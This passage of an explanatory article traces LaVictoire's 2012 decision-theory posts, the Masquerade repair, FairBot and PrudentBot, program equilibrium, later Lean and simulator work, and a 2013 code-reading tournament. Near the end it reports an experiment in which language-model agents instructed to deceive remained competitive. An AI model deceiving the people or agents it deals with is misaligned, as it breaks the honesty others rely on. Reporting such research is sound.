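5. This establishes "if S is provable, then S". The proof system can follow the same reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S.
6. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

LaVictoire's version omits step 3 and infers directly from T being true that Y's check succeeds, although Y needs a proof. Benja Fallenstein later gave a shorter argument in the comments on *Decision Theories, Part 3.75* (2012). If "S and T" has a proof, then S and T each have one, so both programs cooperate and "S and T" is true. Löb's theorem then provides a proof of "S and T". In cousin_it's example, the same theorem led an agent to take 5 instead of 10, but here it leads to a good outcome, mutual cooperation.

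### What was wrong with the argument

One gap is in the claim that X's sanity check finds a proof of S if there is one. No program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. X has to search, and a search that stops may stop too soon. A footnote that LaVictoire credits to Vladimir Nesov gives three ways out:

- An oracle, an imaginary device that always knows whether a proof exists, could do the check. The players would then no longer be programs.
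- The programmer could prove a limit on how long the shortest proof of S is, and make X search at least that far.
- X could search forever. It would then never make a move against, for example, an opponent that cooperates with the matching program but not with X.

Only the second gives a program fit for the tournament, but it requires redoing the argument with explicit limits on proof length.

A more serious flaw emerged over the summer, when LaVictoire discussed the program with Yudkowsky, Slepnev, Nesov, Paul Christiano and others. He later added a warning to the top of the third post, saying that its main result was flawed and that he had at first thought the flaw fatal but had since found a fix. *Part 3.5* explains the problem, renames the program Masquerade, and calls the simple programs it imitates "masks".

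The argument from Löb's theorem begins after both copies have chosen to imitate the matching program. They choose it because it earns 50 against a copy, and LaVictoire had assumed they could prove this. The matching program, which he now called FairBot, cooperates with Masquerade only if it can prove that Masquerade will cooperate. That proof must rule out another mask earning 70 against FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

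An outsider can see that no mask could exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will. But this reasoning depends on FairBot's proof system never proving anything false, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. FairBot therefore can't prove that nobody can exploit it, so it can't determine which mask Masquerade will choose. Two copies of Masquerade have the same problem, since each has to determine how the other treats FairBot.

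A much stronger proof system would let FairBot check Masquerade's possible proofs one by one. That doesn't help when Masquerade meets a copy of itself, because neither copy can have a stronger proof system than the other. LaVictoire tried using a weaker system to compare the masks and a stronger one for the sanity check. This version cooperated with FairBot but not with itself.

He also tried removing some of the masks. The reversing program was especially troublesome, because working out what it and FairBot do against each other takes a stronger proof system than either has. But even with only DefectBot and FairBot left, FairBot couldn't prove that it would defect against DefectBot. It could prove that DefectBot defects, but not that FairBot would never also find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. LaVictoire gave up on the approach and credited Slepnev with suspecting the problem immediately.

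### The repair

He soon found a way around it. The version of Masquerade in *Part 3.75* has only DefectBot and FairBot as masks, and it searches for proofs in a series of increasingly strong systems, starting with Peano arithmetic (PA). PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. In each system, the new FairBot looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates and then for a proof that the opponent defects. It copies the first move it can prove.

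No system has to vouch for its own consistency, because a later one can do it. The main results build on each other:

- PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
- PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because it can rule out that PA also proves that DefectBot cooperates.
- PA+3 proves that Masquerade defects against DefectBot, and that Masquerade and FairBot cooperate with each other.
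- PA+4 proves that two copies of Masquerade cooperate.

A commenter found a gap in the third result. If FairBot found a proof in PA, PA+1 or PA+2 that Masquerade defects, it would defect before reaching PA+3, and it was unclear how PA+3 could rule this out. Fallenstein filled the gap with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, but FairBot has already found a proof in a weaker system that Masquerade defects. Then PA+3 proves both, so it is inconsistent. But if Masquerade really does defect, PA+3 can't prove that FairBot cooperates, since Masquerade would have acted on that proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA+3 must be consistent, which is a contradiction. After working through this, LaVictoire agreed that the proof was complete.

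The repair supports less than the third post claimed. It covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, though LaVictoire sketched a version for other games. It also relies on oracles to determine what each system can prove. LaVictoire expected that ordinary programs could instead use increasing limits on proof length, but he left the details for a later write-up.

Masquerade also misses some chances to exploit other programs. LaVictoire describes a program called StupidBot, which cooperates with any program that PA+4 proves will cooperate with FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with StupidBot and gets 50, when it could have got 70 by defecting.

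One commenter proposed a much simpler program, OpportunisticBot. It defects if a short search proves that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if only a much longer search proves this, and otherwise defects. It cooperates with its copy and defects against CooperateBot. LaVictoire objected that it also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates but takes a long time to show it, when it would have earned more by stopping its search sooner and defecting. The commenter replied that OpportunisticBot cooperates with a slow version of FairBot, while Masquerade, as written, does not.

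### Objections to the third post

LaVictoire himself pointed out one weakness. His program accepts only the best deal that Y would accept from a simple program, and otherwise makes no deal. Suppose one deal gives X 60 and Y 40, another gives X 40 and Y 60, and each gets 10 if there is no deal. Each program would accept the deal that is worse for it from a simple program that offered nothing else. But when the two play each other, X accepts only the first deal and Y only the second, so both sanity checks fail and both get 10.

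The same difficulty can arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma if programs may use random numbers. A commenter imagined a program that cooperates 99% of the time, but only with opponents that always cooperate. LaVictoire said his program would defect against such an opponent if the opponent could have been brought to cooperate fully. He left bargaining in general for a later post.

Another commenter objected that X receives a world already divided into itself, another agent and the game. The real world doesn't come with these labels, and the commenter thought that a decision theory should at least describe how an agent might recognise itself and others there. They later reported that they had discussed this with LaVictoire by email and hadn't got a very good answer. The objection counts against treating the program as a complete decision theory, but it doesn't affect the result for the tournament,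 where the organisers supply the labels.

One reader suggested the name "telepathic" instead of "timeless", because the players have to know so much about each other. Others thought this sounded supernatural, and pointed out that reading a program's code doesn't reveal how its coin flips will land. Another commenter disputed LaVictoire's suggestion that the programs reach deals without ordinary communication, since handing over your complete source code communicates far more than game theorists usually allow. LaVictoire thought that countries with good intelligence about each other's planning might come close to these conditions. He speculated, without giving historical evidence, that Cold War spies had helped to prevent a nuclear war in this way.

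A commenter also asked whether ordinary game theory could produce the same behaviour if the players chose programs instead of moves. If each player can submit CooperateBot, DefectBot or CliqueBot, there are two equilibria, one in which both submit DefectBot and one in which both submit CliqueBot and cooperate. LaVictoire at first agreed that a CDT agent could use this to act like a TDT agent, but then changed his mind, because a CDT program that is already playing treats its output as separate from Y's prediction of it and so still defects. The commenter replied that the real decision is which code to submit, and that this code affects what Y does. Both are right, but about different decisions. A programmer who follows CDT may submit a cooperative program, even though a program that runs CDT will defect.

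### How it compares with Yudkowsky's theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) builds his theory from causal networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. He adds points that stand for the results of abstract computations. His short version, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, is to choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you carry out. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, one such point determines both players' moves. The agent therefore compares a payoff of 50 for mutual cooperation with 30 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

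LaVictoire's program was meant to give TDT's answers to the standard problems, but it gets them by a different method. It tries out simple programs and looks for proofs, and it contains no diagram. LaVictoire conceded in *Part 3.5* that "TDT" was not an appropriate name for it.

The advantage of his approach is that the program needs only source code to start. Yudkowsky admits in the *Ingredients* post that his theory doesn't fully explain how to draw the diagram when computations depend on each other or reason about each other. When a commenter suggested that CDT could also cooperate if it had the right causal diagram, LaVictoire asked how a program was supposed to produce one from the code of a game and an opponent. Later work still used diagrams. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2023) compares TDT with CDT and EDT using Bayesian networks, which represent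 how the probabilities of different facts depend on each other. According to GreaterWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, functional decision theory has since replaced TDT.

### The missing Part IV

LaVictoire ends the third post by promising a fourth, on bargaining and on "one notable problem", which he does not name, where TDT falls short of common sense. In the first post, he had also promised programs for ambient and updateless decision theory, a discussion of real-world complications such as unreliable memory, and links to recent research. In the comments on the third post, he added that the final post would discuss the claim that CDT with an accurate enough model of the world is the same as TDT.

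Part IV never appeared. The only numbered instalments after Part III were 3.5 and 3.75, which dealt with the flaw. In the list of later posts that link to the primer, Parts I to III are followed by *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, of June 2013.

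## The 2013 paper and the influence of the posts

LaVictoire returned to the subject in April 2013, at a workshop in Berkeley run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. With Yudkowsky, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, he developed a program that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, does most of what he had promised in Part III. He announced their joint paper that June in a LessWrong post, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

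The paper's starting point predates the 2012 sequence. In 2010 cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) posted a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and he later proved in an unpublished draft that two copies of it cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credit him with this result in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, where they call the program FairBot.

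### FairBot and PrudentBot

The paper describes its players as formulas of arithmetic instead of programs with limited time. A player X cooperates with Y if X's formula is true of Y's code. FairBot cooperates with X if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves nothing false, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a player that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate by Löb's theorem, for the reason Fallenstein had given for two copies of LaVictoire's program. They cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in different formal systems.

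FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 50 when it could safely have earned 70. The paper argues that decency doesn't require this, comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which it cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. If you did care about the other player's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game might not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

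PrudentBot avoids this mistake by adding a second test. It cooperates with X only if both of these hold:

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second, because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot. DefectBot fails the first test. PrudentBot therefore defects against both.

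FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test. As in the repair of Masquerade, PA+1 proves that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and therefore that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot depends only on the first test. Each bot therefore cooperates if PA proves that the other does, as with two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. A copy of PrudentBot also passes the second test, by the same reasoning about DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate as well.

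PA alone is too weak for the second test. It can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that FairBot or PrudentBot would find a false proof and cooperate with DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would therefore defect against its copy. Using PA+1 for both would not help, because the copy would then search for proofs in PA+1, which can't prove its own consistency either. The second test needs a stronger system than the first. Making that system much stronger is safe and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

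With the payoffs used earlier, the programs earn the following. CliqueBot here is the simplest version, which defects against everything except exact copies.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| FairBot | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| PrudentBot | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

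To cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats some third program. Suppose a program instead decides only by what PA can prove about how its opponent treats it. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the program has to treat the two alike.

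### What the paper achieves and what it leaves out

PrudentBot meets all the primer's criteria for a better theory in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its two tests resemble those in Part III. The first is the sanity check, and the second is a much reduced version of asking how Y would treat a simple program. PrudentBot also improves on Masquerade, the repaired program of 2012, which LaVictoire says could not cooperate with the original FairBot. PrudentBot was found only after Barasz and Herreshoff had written software to work out how two such programs would play against each other.

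Part III had aimed at a rule for any two-player game, but the paper drops this aim. PrudentBot's code contains no payoffs, so it offers no more guidance in other games than CliqueBot did. According to the paper, similar programs for other games would turn those games into bargaining problems without showing how to solve them. Games with three players are harder still, for example when the players must divide a prize and get nothing unless a majority accepts the split. The paper also doesn't contain a working TDT or UDT, which LaVictoire listed among his hopes for later work.

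The paper also shows how hard it is to define the best program. As a reader of Part I had pointed out, someone can always write an opponent that punishes one program in particular. The paper therefore considers only *modal agents*, programs that choose their moves based on what they can prove about how an opponent acts against them and against certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it reacts to details of code that make no difference to behaviour.

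Some modal agents penalize sensible behavior. TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

Other difficulties do not involve spite. JustBot cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. An agent could exploit it by cooperating with FairBot and defecting against JustBot, but no modal agent can tell the two apart. WaitFairBot is a series of programs that look for their proofs in stronger and stronger systems. Each modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with none of the programs past some point in the series, and that point can differ between agents. The authors left out the proof of this claim because it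 was too long. They did not rule out another useful definition of "best".

A reader of the announcement objected that a program that defects whenever it lacks a proof will in practice defect against anyone much smarter than itself. LaVictoire replied that a clever opponent can still make it easy to prove how it will treat the program, even if its behavior in other matches is complicated. He argued that cooperating with opponents the program can't understand would be worse, because programmers would then write incomprehensible programs that defect.

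The 2013 paper asks whether its theorems imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers "no, not yet". Real agents rarely have a reliable copy of each other's code, and the searches for proofs could take impossibly long.

### Program equilibrium before the paper

Economists had been studying programs that read each other's code since the 1980s. Ken Binmore proposed that players might exchange their code before a game, though he thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would still be irrational. According to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 first showed that mutual cooperation is possible, using the program that LaVictoire calls CliqueBot. Ariel Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz later rediscovered it.

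Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in a 2004 paper for a pair of programs where neither programmer can gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are an example. If you replace yours with anything else, the other one defects, and you get at most 30 instead of 50. Tennenholtz and others proved that similar programs can support a wide range of outcomes in other games.

These equilibria are as fragile as CliqueBot's test for identical code. Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that a stray space is enough to break them. The LessWrong writers added a way for programs to cooperate based on what their opponents do, however the opponents' code is written.

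### Limited provers and simulators

Like Masquerade, FairBot as defined above needs an oracle, so it isn't a real program. Andrew Critch dealt with this in 2019 by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches of limited length. His version of FairBot, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") or DupocBot, stops searching for a proof after a fixed number of characters. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

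In the same year Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that simulates its opponent and needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Two copies start a chain of nested simulations, but each simulated program has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chain therefore ends sooner or later, and every program further up copies the cooperation. The program sometimes cooperates with defectors, so with ε at 10% it earns an average of 28 against DefectBot instead of 30. DefectBot gets 34, still much less than the 50 it could have had by cooperating.

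Oesterheld showed in 2022 that the two kinds of program can cooperate. The simulator always cooperates if a proof-based FairBot does, and FairBot can prove this. A proof that FairBot cooperates would therefore yield a proof that the simulator does, so by Löb's theorem, both cooperate. The simulator fails PrudentBot's second test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so Oesterheld relaxes the test to require only that the opponent probably defects against DefectBot. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of them.

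PrudentBot does not cooperate with every close variant of FairBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. This variant is unexploitable and cooperates with a copy of itself. PrudentBot defects against it, however, because to prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 in its second test would cooperate with the variant.

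### Work of 2025 and 2026

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the theory of limited provers in the proof-checking language Lean. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and Lean checks every theorem.

They also solved an open problem about DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one program's code turns it into the other. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any valid proof into another of the same length. So when the programs meet, their searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which can't happen because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that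 its opponent does. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

PrudentBot is harder to handle with limited searches because its second test depends on proving that another program's search will fail. The 2014 paper uses a stronger proof system for this test, but a limited prover can only search for longer. Nobody knows whether a proof that a search fails can be about as short as the proofs the search covers. Where a result depends on the assumption that it can, Duclaux and colleagues say so.

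They then simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which more successful programs became more common. If the open question has one answer, every population they tried ended in full cooperation; if it has the other, 95.9% did. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. When programs knew only roughly what kind of opponent they faced, better information generally led to more cooperation.

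Other researchers have had language models write and read the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

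They also had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's last program before writing its next one. The programs mostly inspected their opponents' code in the first round and did so much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Agents told to cooperate could remain competitive in a simulated population, but so could agents told to deceive. In a second game, about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their score took over the population. Repeated play allows cooperation even between players who can't read code, so these experiments don't test the one-off cooperation that FairBot achieves.

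*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's strategies, which would avoid the need for formal proofs.

### The 2013 tournament

In the summer of 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong much like the one LaVictoire had imagined. Contestants wrote programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round against every other and had ten seconds to read its opponent's code and choose a move.

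*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that Margaret Sy won with 39 points in a field of 21. The programs in second and third place scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, though Sy's was weighted towards defection.

Luck had a lot to do with this. Three entries were identical programs that always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, Quinn's program came first with 37.1, followed by selbram's with 36.2 and Sy's with 35.0. Quinn's cooperated with simple cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, to try to make any opponent simulating it run out of time. selbram's copied what its opponent did in a simulation, but only if the opponent passed a further check. It never cooperated in the original tournament.

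The results are poor evidence against FairBot or PrudentBot. Many contestants struggled with Scheme, and some programs assessed their opponents by checking whether the code contained particular words. Contestants had designed the more elaborate entries to play against other elaborate entries, but many of the opponents were very simple. The tournament does show that a program that cooperates well with its own kind may gain little if few others of that kind take part.

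### How far the posts spread these ideas

The primer, *Decision Theories*, was the most popular post of the series. It has 111 votes and 174 comments on LessWrong, while the later parts have about 26 to 37 votes each. Evidently, many people who liked the introduction did not read the later parts on programs, or did not vote for them.

A few readers said the primer had taught them something. One wrote "I finally understand how someone can possibly justify two-boxing", and another, who had never felt comfortable with decision theories, found it helpful. In the most popular comment, the blogger Scott Alexander praised the post but asked for an equally clear account of the more advanced theories. LaVictoire agreed that no existing post provided one. So the primer probably did more to spread the case against CDT than to teach people how TDT or UDT works.

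Yudkowsky and Wei Dai had published their theories on LessWrong before LaVictoire's primer explained them, and the site's *Decision Theory FAQ* covered much of the same ground for beginners in 2013. Someone who read all of these could hardly say which had persuaded them. Vote counts don't show this either, and people who already favoured one-boxing may also have been the most likely to vote.

The influence of the technical posts is easier to trace, and it came mostly through the paper. LaVictoire's announcement links to every part of the sequence, and more than thirty posts and comments from 2013 to 2024 link to the announcement. Researchers cite the paper instead. Oesterheld lists it as a reference, as do Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, and neither work lists the 2012 posts.

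Barasz and colleagues don't list those posts either. They credit the alternatives to CDT and EDT proposed for Newcomb's problem as inspiration, citing Drescher's book and Altair's comparison of decision algorithms. The best evidence that the sequence shaped the paper is that LaVictoire helped write both and presented PrudentBot as an improvement on Masquerade. Slepnev came up with FairBot, the idea that later researchers have built on most.
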